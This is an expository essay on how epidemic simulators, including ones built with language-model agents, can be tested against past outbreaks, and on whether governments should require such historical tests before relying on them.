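People also react to the projections themselves. Alessandro Vespignani told Northeastern University (2025) that an epidemic spreads differently if people take precautions, whereas rain falls whether or not everyone opens an umbrella.

In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, the philosophers van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) argue that *Report 9* may have changed the epidemic through advice, policy and private behaviour. On 18 March 2020, two days after first discussing the report, the government's scientific advisers stopped offering a range of options and called for immediate school closures. Ministers adopted most of the report's recommendations within days. People who saw its graph of patients far outnumbering critical-care beds may have cut their contacts more than the rules required. The philosophers consider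 this effect on private behaviour more speculative than the other two. The new hospital data may explain much of the change in advice and policy.

A change of policy doesn't prove *Report 9*'s 510,000 deaths wrong, because the figure was a projection for a particular scenario. Private reactions are harder to handle, because they can change a value inside the simulator. Germany had a rule that let a household meet one other person at a time, which people could obey by seeing the same friend every week or a different friend every night. How people interpret such a rule depends on how frightened they are, which may in turn depend on the projection.

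Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that a model can succeed by changing an epidemic for the better. They compare the modeller to a doctor who warns a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he stops smoking. If the patient stops and lives, nobody calls the doctor incompetent. However, the doctor's warning rests on the histories of many people who kept smoking, while modellers facing a new virus have no comparable record of countries that did nothing.

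The makers of any model could also use this defence. They can say that the warning worked if fewer people die than projected, or that people grew tired of the rules if more die. Critics have good reason to distrust an explanation that fits both outcomes.

If modellers state in advance what behaviour each scenario assumes, they can later score the scenario that best matched what people did. This makes it possible to test the defence that a projection was wrong because people heeded its warning. If the warning worked, contact surveys or phone data should show that people reduced their contacts after it was published, and by enough to explain the gap between projected and actual deaths. A successful warning can't explain why more people died than projected, so it can't account for the error in CovidSim's runs of the strict scenarios from *Report 9*, which projected too few deaths.

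A good effect isn't evidence that a model was accurate either, since a false alarm can also make people careful. Van Basshuysen and colleagues therefore want people to consider a model's influence only when judging it afterwards, not when building or choosing it. They also warn that the belief that the Imperial projections had been too pessimistic may have made the British government more reluctant to impose the short lockdown that its advisers wanted in autumn 2020.

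### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's 23,000 deaths

A modelled counterfactual was central to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's judgement on the British government in November 2025. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* said lockdown should have come a week earlier, on 16 March 2020, and that "modelling shows" there would then have been approximately 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. That is 48% of the deaths in the first wave, according to the BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*.

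BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* soon obscured the condition by reporting that the delay "led to 23,000 more deaths". Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson complained that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, which traced the figure to Ferguson's team at Imperial. Heneghan and Jefferson have a point about the wording, because a model can estimate how many people would have lived but can't show it the way death certificates show how many died.

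An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) also called the size of the effect "simply not credible", citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns cut COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. The size is less surprising given how fast infections can grow. If a lockdown on 16 March had reduced transmission as much as the real one did, the epidemic would have followed much the same path from a lower starting point. The earlier date would have prevented 48% of the deaths if infections had slightly less than doubled in the intervening week, and about 80% if they had kept doubling every three days, as may have happened in early March.

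The 3% average is a weak counterargument because it combines places that acted at different stages of their epidemics, and researchers also had to estimate it without seeing what would have happened otherwise. But if the order added little to what people were already doing, issuing it earlier would also have achieved little. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, question whether full stay-at-home lockdowns were necessary to reverse waves of infection.

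Wood and colleagues rely on a counterfactual themselves when they estimate what the response cost. They subtract recorded deaths from the half a million projected in *Report 9* to get at most about 300,000 lives saved, or 3 million years of life. Dividing a cost of £1 trillion by those 3 million years gives more than £300,000 per year of life, over ten times the usual British limit for approving a medicine. But the £1 trillion counts borrowing and lost economic activity as costs of the measures, although frightened people would have stayed away from shops and restaurants anyway. Wood and colleagues accept that some of the damage would have occurred under any response.

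The Inquiry's estimate also depends on people obeying a lockdown on 16 March as well as they did a week later, when the danger was more obvious. The Inquiry said that if the advice to isolate and keep apart had come before 16 March, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. Fewer people would have been infected by then, so weaker measures might have been enough. If so, giving that advice sooner might have saved some of the lives that an earlier lockdown saves in a model.

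## How can simulators that use language models be tested on the past?

An estimate such as the UK Inquiry's 23,000 deaths depends on how people would have behaved under a different policy. Some modellers now generate that behaviour with a large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Others use language models to write the simulator's code. Both uses make tests against past outbreaks harder to interpret, because the training text may already describe the outbreak the simulator is supposed to reproduce.

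### Simulated people who answer questions

In an ordinary individual-based model, the modeller writes the rule that decides whether a simulated person accepts a vaccine. *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2025) replaced that rule with a language model. Their simulator, VacSim, has 100 simulated people, or agents, with traits drawn from a US survey that collected 13 million responses about COVID-19 vaccines between January 2021 and February 2022.

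To represent an agent, the program gives the language model four kinds of information each simulated week: invented news stories, the government's vaccination policy, the current rate of emergency visits for COVID-19 and posts by other agents. The model writes a post in the agent's name, then gives a probability for each of four answers, from "definitely not" to "definitely", to whether the agent would get vaccinated. The agent's memory consists of its traits and the five most important lessons from earlier weeks, as summarised by the model.

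Early trials suggested that the language models leaned towards vaccination, so the team adjusted the probabilities with a number called the temperature, T:

adjusted probability of an answer = P^(1/T) / (sum of P^(1/T) over all four answers)

Suppose the model gives an agent's four possible answers probabilities of 10%, 10%, 35% and 45%. The first two answers count as hesitant, so the agent has a 20% chance of being hesitant. A temperature of 2 raises that to about 33%, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to about 6%. For each language model, the team tried six temperatures and kept the one that brought hesitancy after five weeks closest to the survey's starting level of 45%. Three models came within about 0.6 percentage points on average, but Llama-3.2 and GPT-4o mini were still more than 20 points off.

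This is calibration to a single number. The team then checked the models for consistency. A strong policy, such as a $50 payment, should reduce hesitancy more than a weak one, such as $10, and favourable news should reduce it more than unfavourable news. Every model passed the news check. But with Haiku, GPT-4o and Phi, some policies made the agents more hesitant, so the team dropped those models. The team also had GPT-4o grade whether each agent's answers fitted its traits and memories. Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 did best.

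These checks can catch a model that gives implausible results, but using them means assuming part of what a government would want to find out. For example, an official who wants to know whether $50 persuades more people than $10 learns little from a simulator if its makers rejected language models whose answer to that question they considered wrong.

Hou and colleagues then ran the Llama-3.1 version for 35 weeks under several strong policies and compared the results with the survey. The best curve had an average error of 2.82%. But each run used a single policy, while real governments combined several, and the team chose the best curve after seeing the survey data. The match therefore can't show how much any policy achieved.

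The team's evidence about policy effects came from the opinions of 18 university researchers, who ranked six policies by how well they expected them to work. The Llama-3.1 agents put 13 of the 15 possible pairs of policies in the same order. A random ranking would agree or disagree with the researchers at least this strongly about 5.6% of the time. The agreement may also arise because the researchers had read the same material the model was trained on, since the policies came from strategies that the CDC had published. The team warns against treating the results as policy guidance.

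A language model can also state a fact about behaviour correctly and then generate people who contradict it. *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind, 2026) tested this with 28 known relationships among people who inject drugs, such as the higher rate of overdoses among those who are homeless. Asked directly, three language models gave the right direction for 82–93% of the relationships. The people they simulated showed the right direction for only 46–68%, where random guessing would get about half. For example, all three models answered that the more people inject drugs, the less they smoke or snort them, but in two of the models the simulated people who injected more also smoked and snorted more. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the effect of homelessness in 7–43% of the comparisons.

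Even when the training text contains the right answer, the simulated people may not act on it. This complicates the worry about recall but doesn't remove it.

### Programs that write the simulator

*Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (Datta, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes EpiAgent, a system from the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech that builds a simulator from a written description. The user might describe an epidemic in which immunity fades and only people over 65 get boosters. EpiAgent looks up relevant passages in epidemiology textbooks, and a language model draws a flow graph, which shows the groups in the model and how people can move between them. The graph for the SIR model is S → I → R. If immunity fades, it also needs an arrow from R back to S.

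The system then uses further prompts to check the graph against the description, and sends it back if, for example, people can die without having been infected. Once the graph passes, a language model turns it into code inside a fixed template that prevents the model from changing how the simulator is trained. If the program crashes, the system returns the error message to the model for another attempt. An ordinary optimisation method then calibrates the simulator to recorded infections and deaths. Finally, the system checks that no group has a negative number of people and that the population adds up, and language models judge whether the results are plausible.

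The team tested EpiAgent only on COVID-19, using the US Scenario Modeling Hub's archive and data on deaths from several other places. In the main example, the hub's six scenarios combined three booster policies with two assumptions about how well a new variant escapes immunity. The simulators projected fewer infections when more people were vaccinated and more infections when the variant was better at escaping immunity. Any sensible model should do that, so the result checks the simulators' logic but not the size of the effects they project.

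Letting the transmission and recovery rates change over time cut the average error in the national figures by 80%, and having a neural network set those rates cut it by about 90%. As with any simulator, this extra freedom makes a good match less informative. In *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling*, for example, one faulty graph left out the loss of immunity, and its projections were visibly wrong. Another faulty graph produced reasonable-looking curves because the calibrated parameters compensated for the error. Wrong graphs led to wrong projections in just over 87% of cases, and in the rest nobody could have found the mistake by looking at the curves.

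Checking the graph separately is better than judging the curve alone, but it works best for a disease that textbooks already describe. In early 2020 nobody knew how quickly immunity to the new coronavirus would fade, so EpiAgent could not have relied on a textbook to decide whether to draw an arrow for fading immunity. A language model trained after the pandemic could include that arrow from hindsight, which would make the simulator look better when tested on 2020 than it could have been at the time.

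Other systems leave the language model less to invent. *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* describes software in which the model fills in a short settings file, the program rejects impossible values, and tested library code runs the simulation. The developers compared 50 sessions with and without this arrangement, but they measured time, cost and the amount of text generated, not agreement with an outbreak. Their longer example used an imaginary virus in Italy. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a system that carries out a whole modelling study and writes the paper for about $1.57. Human experts and another language model graded its work. Graders can spot poor methods this way, but they can't tell whether a real epidemic would have followed the simulated course.

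### Recall of a famous outbreak

Nobody can list everything that a language model absorbed about COVID-19, whereas CovidSim's modellers can list everything they put into it about the 1957 influenza pandemic. If a language model simulates French people in November 2020 and has them cut their contacts by two-thirds, it may have inferred how people respond to a lockdown, or it may be repeating what newspapers and scientific papers reported, which would not help in the next epidemic.

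Testing on a held-out region protects against recall only if the language model's training text contained little about that region's epidemic. A modeller who calibrates on Paris and tests on Lyon doesn't get this protection, because the training text covers both cities.

Removing names and dates may not be enough to stop a language model from recognising a past outbreak. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) shows a similar problem with cancer trials. Four language models received descriptions of 675 trials without the title, registry number or number of patients, and still gave the exact registry number for 43–69% of the trials. An epidemic with a strict spring lockdown, a quiet summer and a second lockdown in the autumn may be just as easy to identify.

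In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much such clues matter for an epidemic. Their system, GABLE, starts with diaries in which French people listed everyone they met on one day before the pandemic. For each week of 2020–21, a language model is given the current restrictions and the state of the epidemic, and selects which of those meetings would still take place. An ordinary transmission model then uses the remaining contacts. With each of three language models, simulated daily contacts fell from 12.7 to between 3.2 and 3.7 in the first lockdown, close to an estimate of 3.4 based on people's movements.

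The researchers calibrated the transmission model to total hospital admissions and held back the age breakdown for testing. With pre-pandemic contacts, the simulator came within about 2% of the total, but it projected 24% too many admissions of adults under 65 and 10% too few of older people. Contacts from GPT-4o mini reduced those errors to 10% and 3%. Contacts estimated from real movements also performed well, and no method was best for every age group.

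GABLE also made forecasts up to four weeks ahead for autumn 2020. Its prompts named France and gave the real case numbers, but left out the date and the name of the disease. To check whether the model was remembering the real epidemic, the team repeated the work with GPT-4o mini, once with fewer clues and once with everything disclosed.

| What the prompt revealed | Average forecast score (lower is better) | Error in total admissions when reconstructing 2020–21 |
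|---|---|---|
| No country, disease or date, and case numbers only in words | 1,380 | +2.4% |
| France and the real case numbers | 1,298 | +2.9% |
| France, COVID-19, the real case numbers and the date | 1,241 | +2.2% |

The forecasts improved with each additional clue, as they would if the language model were recalling the epidemic. But the difference between forecasts with the most and fewest clues was only about 10%, and part of it may have come from the exact case numbers, which would help any forecaster. The same transmission model with contacts held at their latest level scored 2,443, so GABLE's advantage over it hardly depended on the names and dates.

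This is reassuring about the clues that the team removed, but less so about recall in general, because even the most heavily masked prompt listed the restrictions and how many weeks they had lasted. The model may have identified the epidemic from those. Asking it to name the outbreak, as Fezzi did with the trials, would be a simple further check. A larger language model might also remember more than GPT-4o mini. The GABLE researchers accept that they cannot rule out recall and say that the system still needs to be tested on a new epidemic.

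*SocietyBench* (2026) found a similarly small effect when it tested forecasts of five events, which included a tariff dispute and a stock-market crisis but no epidemics. Restoring the real names and dates changed its calibration score by one point on average.

### Outbreaks after the training cut-off

A stronger remedy is to test the simulator on an outbreak that happened after the model's training cut-off, the date when its training text ends. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of forecasting systems, recommends using such data and warns that models may still recall events when researchers only mask dates.

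The effect can be large. Fezzi scored how well GPT-5.5 distinguished cancer trials that ran to completion from those that stopped early, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on the older trials and 0.65 on trials whose outcome appeared only after its cut-off. Lost recall may not explain the whole drop, because the newer trials may have been harder. Recall also doesn't seem to explain the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 has a later cut-off than GPT-5.5, but its lead was smallest on the trials that only Claude could have read about, where recall should have helped it most.

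The Central African Ebola outbreak of 2026 would be a suitable test for GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, as long as the model can't search the web. Once developers train new models on reports about that outbreak, modellers will need a different outbreak to test those models. They also can't assume that a new model behaves like the old one, because changing the language model changed the results in VacSim and GABLE.

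Researchers can also test simulators against human behaviour that hardly anyone has written about, which a language model is less likely to recall. *The Epi-LLM Framework* (Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated people (agents) with students who had played a 15-day epidemic game on their phones at a university in Baghdad. On days when players chose quarantine, they earned fewer points but could not be infected. The researchers gave the agents the students' survey answers about health. Among both students and agents, those who thought the disease was more serious quarantined more, but health beliefs explained only a little of the behaviour. Telling the agents that they lived in China, Iraq, Kenya or Britain did not by itself produce cultural differences. A limitation of the game is that players risked points rather than their lives.

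Code written by a language model can benefit from hindsight even if the model has memorized nothing about the outbreak. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a Google system that writes forecasting programs, scores them and improves the best ones. In a retrospective test on US COVID-19 hospital admissions in 2024–25, its forecast errors were 11% lower than those of the CDC's ensemble.

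Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced virtually all of that advantage to data revisions. Hospitals often report late, so health agencies revise recent figures for weeks. The Google programs had used the final figures, while the teams in the CDC's ensemble had only the first reports. The two did equally well where the latest figure later changed by at most 1%, but the Google forecasts' errors were 31% lower where it changed by more than a quarter.

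The next winter's comparison was fairer because the Google team submitted its forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a combination of machine-written models matched or beat the CDC's ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. The team had changed its method, so this result doesn't confirm the earlier 11% figure, but it does show that machine-written models can forecast very well when the outcome is still unknown.

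### What emergency planners wanted to check

Officials may ask for a comparison with the past even when nobody requires one. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes work with a university's emergency-preparedness team, from May 2024 to August 2025, on a simulation of the university's graduation ceremony. The simulation eventually had 13,000 language-model agents, which moved through the crowd and passed on information during imagined emergencies.

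The planners distrusted the simulation at first. They knew about older evacuation models but had not used them because they doubted that the models captured the details of their events. They engaged seriously only when they could check the outputs they cared about against reality. Li and colleagues therefore recommend starting with situations that officials can verify. Even an imperfect early version was useful because it prompted the planners to explain aspects of people's roles and relationships they had never written down.

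A graduation ceremony suits this approach because it happens every year, and the team writes a report on what went wrong after each major event. A health ministry facing a new virus has much less to compare a simulation with. The planners' trust does not prove that the simulation is accurate, since a simulated crowd that behaves realistically at an ordinary ceremony may still react unrealistically to a gunman. They used the simulation to help train volunteers, revise evacuation procedures and plan changes to the site, not to predict an emergency.

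## Should governments require a historical test before they use a simulator?

Most critics of epidemic simulators want modellers to run historical tests routinely and officials to ask for the results. Few propose banning untested simulators. But a government could require a simulator to reproduce a past epidemic before officials use it to make decisions. Whether this rule would help depends on how much passing the test proves and on what officials would use instead of a simulator that hadn't passed.

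### Why require a test?

Governments use simulators for decisions that are expensive and hard to undo. Nobody can reverse a cull of livestock, and children can't easily make up for months without school. Hyder and colleagues gave a similar reason for testing the Montreal influenza simulator. They argued that researchers must "critically and continually evaluate" a model's predictions because policymakers act on them and society suffers when those actions fail.

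A simulator's output can also look more certain than it is. In *Wrong but Useful*, Holmdahl and Buckee (2020) warned that the range around a projection usually reflects only one kind of uncertainty, such as chance or an unknown infectious period. Modellers less often show how unsure they are that they have described transmission correctly. Holmdahl and Buckee thought this could create "an inflated sense of confidence". An official who knew that half the true figures in past tests had fallen outside a simulator's 95% ranges would trust its next range less.

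Errors also do less harm if they are found between epidemics. The bug that left some runs of the LSHTM simulator without an epidemic would have been a nuisance in a quiet year, but in 2020 the simulator was helping to shape lockdown policy.

Finally, modellers have more reason to be careful if their simulator can fail a test. Defenders of CovidSim often point out that its scenario projections were conditional, so a mismatch with events doesn't refute them. The philosopher Robert Northcott (2022), in *Pandemic Modeling, Good and Bad*, replied that "if a model really cannot be tested empirically, that is a bad thing".

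Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell (2025), in *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, make the most detailed case for retrospective tests. They examine two sets of projections by the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised the British government. In July 2021, before England lifted most restrictions, SAGE projected that daily hospital admissions would peak between 100 and 10,000. The peak was about 1,000, but the range was too wide for planning. In December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread, SAGE projected a peak of 600 to 6,000 deaths a day in England if restrictions stayed roughly as they were. They did, and deaths peaked at 202 a day.

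SAGE could have tested its models by rerunning them on earlier stages of the pandemic with real data on how much people moved around and checking the forecasts, but Streicher and colleagues say it never did. They think governments should keep using models that simulate transmission only if the models at least match simple trend projections on past episodes. One of the three, who had worked in the LSHTM modelling team, wrote shortly before Omicron that modellers "continued to deploy their essentially unverified models again and again".

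The researchers picked two episodes that went badly, so their paper can't show how often SAGE's models failed. They also treat the December projection as a forecast because the restrictions it assumed stayed in place. But people can become more cautious without any new rule, so some of the gap may come from behaviour the scenario didn't include. The complaint about missing checks is still fair, because by December 2021 SAGE had well over a year of its own projections to score.

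Even an easy test can be worth requiring, because a failure can be more informative than a pass. Suppose a ministry has 20 simulators, of which ten are sound. Nine of the sound ones pass a historical test, but so do six of the unsound ones, because their makers could adjust them enough to fit the record. A simulator that passes then has a 60% chance of being sound, only slightly above the 50% before the test, while one that fails has a 20% chance.

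### Why not wait for a test?

A new disease has no past outbreaks to test a simulator against. Dembek, Chekol and Wu (2018) call for frequent validation in *Best practice assessment of disease modelling for infectious disease outbreaks*, a review funded by a US defence agency. But they also note that modellers build the best model of an epidemic after it has ended, and that a new pandemic is especially hard to model because historical data are missing. If governments had required a test on the same disease, no simulator of COVID-19 could have qualified in March 2020. Ministers would still have had to decide whether to close schools, using their own judgement, which nobody had tested against past epidemics either.

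If infections double every three days, a government that waits two weeks for the result of a historical test will face about 25 times as many infections by the time it arrives. Chris Whitty, later England's chief medical officer, wrote that a paper that is 80% right before a decision is worth ten that are 95% right afterwards. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* quotes him approvingly, along with his condition that authors make clear the limitations that result from working quickly.

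Old outbreaks may also be poor tests because society has changed so much since. Smieszek and colleagues chose a recent influenza season over a famous pandemic for this reason. Office workers in 1957 had no laptops to take home, so a simulator could reproduce that year's pandemic well and still badly misjudge what happens when a government tells people to work from home.

In 2001 David King, the British government's chief scientific adviser, offered Parliament a different reason to trust the foot-and-mouth models. They were "learning from the way this outbreak happened", he said in testimony quoted by Christley and colleagues. The modellers had estimated incubation periods and other values from the early weeks, and their predictions for the following weeks looked impressive when compared with the data. Using data from the current outbreak is an advantage over testing a model on an old epidemic.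 But the comparison covered only the number of cases under the policy that officials followed. It couldn't show how many farms the contiguous cull would save, which Parliament needed to know.

A badly designed requirement could even favour the worse model. In 1990 the bell curve used to forecast the end of AIDS closely matched six years of data. A rule that required only a good fit to past cases would have allowed its use.

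Holmdahl and Buckee object more fundamentally that many simulators are not meant to predict. They say epidemiologists often use models to work out what various assumptions imply, because each infection can cause more infections, and the results are hard to follow by intuition. In May 2020, for example, they noted that blood surveys showed most people had not yet caught the virus. They concluded that cutting contacts must have done more than immunity to slow it, and that infections could rise again once societies reopened. This conclusion was right, and it did not require an accurate death toll.

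They offer users of models five questions instead of a test:

- What is the model for, and over what period?
- What does it assume, for instance about immunity?
- How does it show uncertainty?
- Which data did the modellers fit it to?
- Does it suit the place in question?

An official could answer all five questions from a well-written paper in an afternoon. But none of them covers whether the model has ever reproduced an epidemic. A modeller could describe every assumption honestly and still have a simulator that always predicts twice as many deaths as occur.

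The dispute is partly about what officials would use instead. Holmdahl and Buckee think that exploring an epidemic's possible courses without a model is almost impossible. Northcott thinks that careful reasoning from the experience of China, Italy and earlier epidemics would have served Britain better than CovidSim did, even if it yielded only rough projections. The SIR equations are an option between the two. They give almost the same death toll for an unchecked epidemic as *Report 9* did, and anyone can check the arithmetic. If governments barred complex simulators until they had passed a test, officials could still use these equations. They would lose mainly the detailed comparisons between policies, which the simulators' makers have tested least.

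### Adequate for what?

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose rather than by how faithfully it represents the world overall. For example, a rough map may be good enough for finding a town but not for finding a house. In Parker's view, adequacy depends on the user and the circumstances as well as on the model.

*Report 9* shows why the purpose matters. Judging by Scotland's first wave, it overestimated the demand for critical-care beds about sevenfold. It projected that an epidemic with no measures would require about 36 times as many critical-care beds as Britain had. Even a seventh of that demand would have been about five times capacity, so the model was accurate enough to show that doing nothing would overwhelm hospitals. Under the best three-month package of milder measures, however, the same correction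 removes almost the whole shortage, so the model was not accurate enough to justify rejecting that package on the grounds of a bed shortage.

If Parker is right, a government can't certify a simulator once for every use and has to ask for a test that fits each one. A ministry that wants to know when to open extra wards should ask whether the simulator has predicted the timing of past peaks. Kopec, Finès and colleagues (2010) similarly concluded in *Validation of population-based disease simulation models* that the role of outside data depends on whether a model is for prediction or for comparing decisions. They reviewed mainly models of diseases that don't spread from person to person, but their conclusion also applies to epidemic simulators.

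Modellers can abuse this idea by saying, after a bad prediction, that the model was only for exploring possibilities. Officials can prevent this by making modellers write down the model's purpose beforehand, along with the size of error that would make it useless for that purpose. For *Report 9*, officials could have asked how wrong the critical-care figure would have to be before the milder package became feasible.

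### Northcott's moons

Northcott doubts that passing a test on an old epidemic is worth much. He compares two moons. Astronomers can predict the path of a newly discovered moon with Newton's law of gravity because gravity works the same way everywhere. The law's success with other moons is good evidence that it will work for this one, even if a passing comet disturbs the path. The second moon is a toy on a string, which a child is carrying around a toy planet. Someone who sees that she is enjoying herself could predict that she will keep going, and would often be right. But she may get bored, or a friend may want a turn, so an observer has to find out what is happening in that room on that day.

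Northcott calls the first approach a master-model strategy and the second a contextual one. He thinks epidemics resemble the toy moon, because the relations between causes and effects vary with the virus, the place and the politics. He thinks *Report 9* failed because it used a model built for influenza and assumed the same relations would hold for COVID-19.

He gives several examples. The report predicted that stopping mass gatherings would have relatively little effect. That may be true of influenza, but large "super-spreader" events seem to have driven much of the transmission of COVID-19. The report also kept the death rate fixed in the scenario without measures, although hospitals would have had to turn away nearly all their seriously ill patients. If 2% of infected people had died as a result, the projected deaths would have risen from 510,000 to more than a million. The report also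 treated hospital capacity as independent of school closures, although some nurses and doctors would have had to stay home with their children.

Northcott contrasts this with a December 2020 study by Erik Volz and colleagues, also mostly at Imperial College London. Several of them, including Ferguson, had worked on *Report 9*, so the modellers' skill does not explain the difference. Volz's team asked only whether the new Alpha variant spread more easily in England that autumn, and by how much.

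One of their methods compared almost 2,000 samples of Alpha with nearly 50,000 of other variants. The calculation behind such a comparison is short:

odds of Alpha after n generations = starting odds × (R of Alpha / R of the old variant)ⁿ

A generation is the time from one infection to the next, which the modellers put at 6.5 days. The old variant's R was about 1. If Alpha's R were 1.5 and it caused 10% of infections at the start, it would cause about 36% after four generations, or 26 days. The modellers didn't have to predict how people would respond to restrictions, because both variants were spreading among the same people at the same time.

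Four other analyses, using test results, the variant's geographical spread and genetic data, gave similar answers, with Alpha's R higher by 0.4 to 0.7. The team also ruled out a shorter incubation period as the explanation. If that were the only difference, Alpha's cases should have fallen faster than the old variant's in areas where the epidemic was shrinking, and they didn't. Volz and colleagues warned against applying the figure in other conditions, and Alpha's advantage did change later.

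This is strong work, but Volz and colleagues estimated something that was already happening, whereas ministers in March 2020 had to know what would happen under measures that Britain had never tried. No amount of local data could have settled that. Northcott replies that the important difference is whether a model is supported by evidence, not whether it is used to look forwards or backwards. That is a fair reason to trust *Report 9* less, but it doesn't give ministers another way to compare the measures, apart from rough reasoning from other countries.

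He also overstates his case when he concludes that CovidSim's advice carries "no epistemic weight at all". Some relations in an epidemic are fairly stable. Infections slow as fewer people remain susceptible, and deaths follow infections by a few weeks. These regularities help explain why forecasts a few weeks ahead have often been accurate on new data.

His argument implies that a required test could mislead officials. If the government had required CovidSim to reproduce an influenza pandemic, a pass might have made officials more confident in its results for mass gatherings, where influenza was probably a bad guide. A failure would also have been hard to interpret, unless the modellers could trace it to something that would matter for the next disease too, such as leaving out people's voluntary caution.

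Northcott trusts the calculation for the Alpha variant partly because similar ones had worked before, and he writes that past successes are the best way to learn when a model is likely to succeed again. This suggests testing a simulator on several different kinds of epidemics to find out where it fails, instead of on one epidemic to see whether it passes.

### What the standards ask for now

None of the main official or professional standards makes a historical test a condition for using an epidemic simulator.

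*Model transparency and validation* (2012) is still the clearest professional advice, and it describes five types of validity. Experts judge whether the model is reasonable (face validity), and modellers check the code (verification). Modellers also compare the results with other models (cross validity), with real-world results (external validity) and with events that happen after the prediction (predictive validity). A historical test is a form of external validation, which the guidance advises but does not require.

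A new joint task force is to update this guidance, which ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, produced with another body in 2012. ISPOR's *Model Validation II Task Force* page lists the reasons, including more complex models, the arrival of AI and wide differences in what countries require. The update will concentrate on health-economic models, so it may be of little use for outbreak simulators.

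Advice alone seems to have changed little. *Under reporting of validation efforts for health economic models* (2025) found that only 36% of the studies it reviewed reported comparing their results with empirical data, while 52% reported comparing them with other models. Overall reporting had not changed significantly from the decade before. This is some of the best evidence for requiring modellers at least to report their tests.

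British government analysts follow the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), which replaced a 2015 edition. The book does not require a historical test. It uses "shall" for mandatory rules and "should" for recommendations. For example, somebody independent of the analyst shall check every analysis, and the effort should be in proportion to the risk. A department that commissions work from outsiders, such as universities, remains accountable for its quality. For ordinary models, the book comes closest to requiring a historical test when it says that experts should help to assure complex work, "ideally" with tests against "independent reference cases". A well-recorded past epidemic could be such a case.

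The advice on AI is more specific. Analysts who design machine-learning models should consider testing the final version on data they did not use to build it. Testing on held-out data may therefore be more clearly recommended for a simulator with language-model agents than for CovidSim.

The book also defines validation as ensuring that an analysis meets the needs of its users. By that definition, a department could call a simulator validated without comparing it with any outbreak, although the book lists accuracy among the things to check. Modellers have no agreed meaning for the word, as Istrate notes in *Models we Can Trust* (2021). If a government only ordered them to "validate" their simulators, each team would use its own definition.

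There is an exception for urgent work, where the need for analysis may outweigh the risk of poor quality. Most modelling at the start of an epidemic would qualify. Analysts who run out of time should still state which checks are missing, much as Whitty asked.

In 2016, the World Health Organization helped produce GATHER, a checklist for publishing estimates of health indicators such as death rates. Under GATHER, researchers are asked to report how well their model performed only if they evaluated it. The checklist was not written for outbreak simulators and does not require a historical test.

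Federal agencies in the United States have no general rule requiring a historical test either. The Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on environmental models, which Kopec and colleagues include among the published guidelines, recommends comparing a model with real data, but it is not binding and does not cover epidemics. American health agencies rely more on scoring forecasts as results come in, and the CDC dropped its COVID-19 case forecasts after they had performed badly. This practice is stricter than the written guidance, but it works only for forecasts, because projections of policies that nobody adopts cannot be compared with results.

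### Rules short of a ban

A government could avoid the problem of a new disease by testing the general parts of a simulator in advance, including its code, its population and its rules for who meets whom. When a new pathogen appeared, modellers would add its R0, incubation period and death rate. Testing CovidSim this way between 2006 and 2020 would have delayed nothing in March 2020, though it could not have caught the error about critical care. To reduce the risk Northcott describes, the tests should include diseases that spread in different ways, such as influenza and SARS. Each test should also compare the simulator with a simple baseline, like the one the Montreal simulator hardly beat.

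Officials could also demand more evidence as the stakes rise, as the AQuA Book recommends. But the stakes are often highest at the start of a pandemic, when evidence is scarcest, so a flat demand for more evidence would rule out simulators when officials most want them. A better rule would limit what officials do based on a weakly tested model. They might order extra ventilators because of it, since they can store or sell the ones they don't need, but they should want much better evidence before they slaughter healthy herds.

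Using several models is an easier safeguard, and combined forecasts have a good record, but the models have to differ. SAGE reported on four models in July 2021 and two in December, and all simulated transmission in similar ways. Streicher and colleagues recommend adding methods of a different kind. Omicron had already peaked in South Africa, so in December 2021 they took the peak in Gauteng province, adjusted it for population and unrecorded deaths, and projected a worst case of 350 deaths a day for the United Kingdom. That is equivalent to about 295 for England, where the actual peak was 202.

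Streicher and colleagues also suggest a check that needs no model: dividing projected deaths by projected hospital admissions. SAGE's upper limits were 6,000 deaths and 10,000 admissions a day, a ratio of 60%. In England's earlier waves the ratio had fallen from 43% to 32% and then to 16%, and many more people now had some immunity. The actual ratio turned out to be about 10%. SAGE may not have meant the two upper limits to go together, but anyone who had done the division would have known to ask whether they did. SAGE had some reason to be careful with the South African figures, since the two populations differed in age and vaccination. Streicher and colleagues accept this and say only that SAGE should have compared those figures with its own models and explained the gap.

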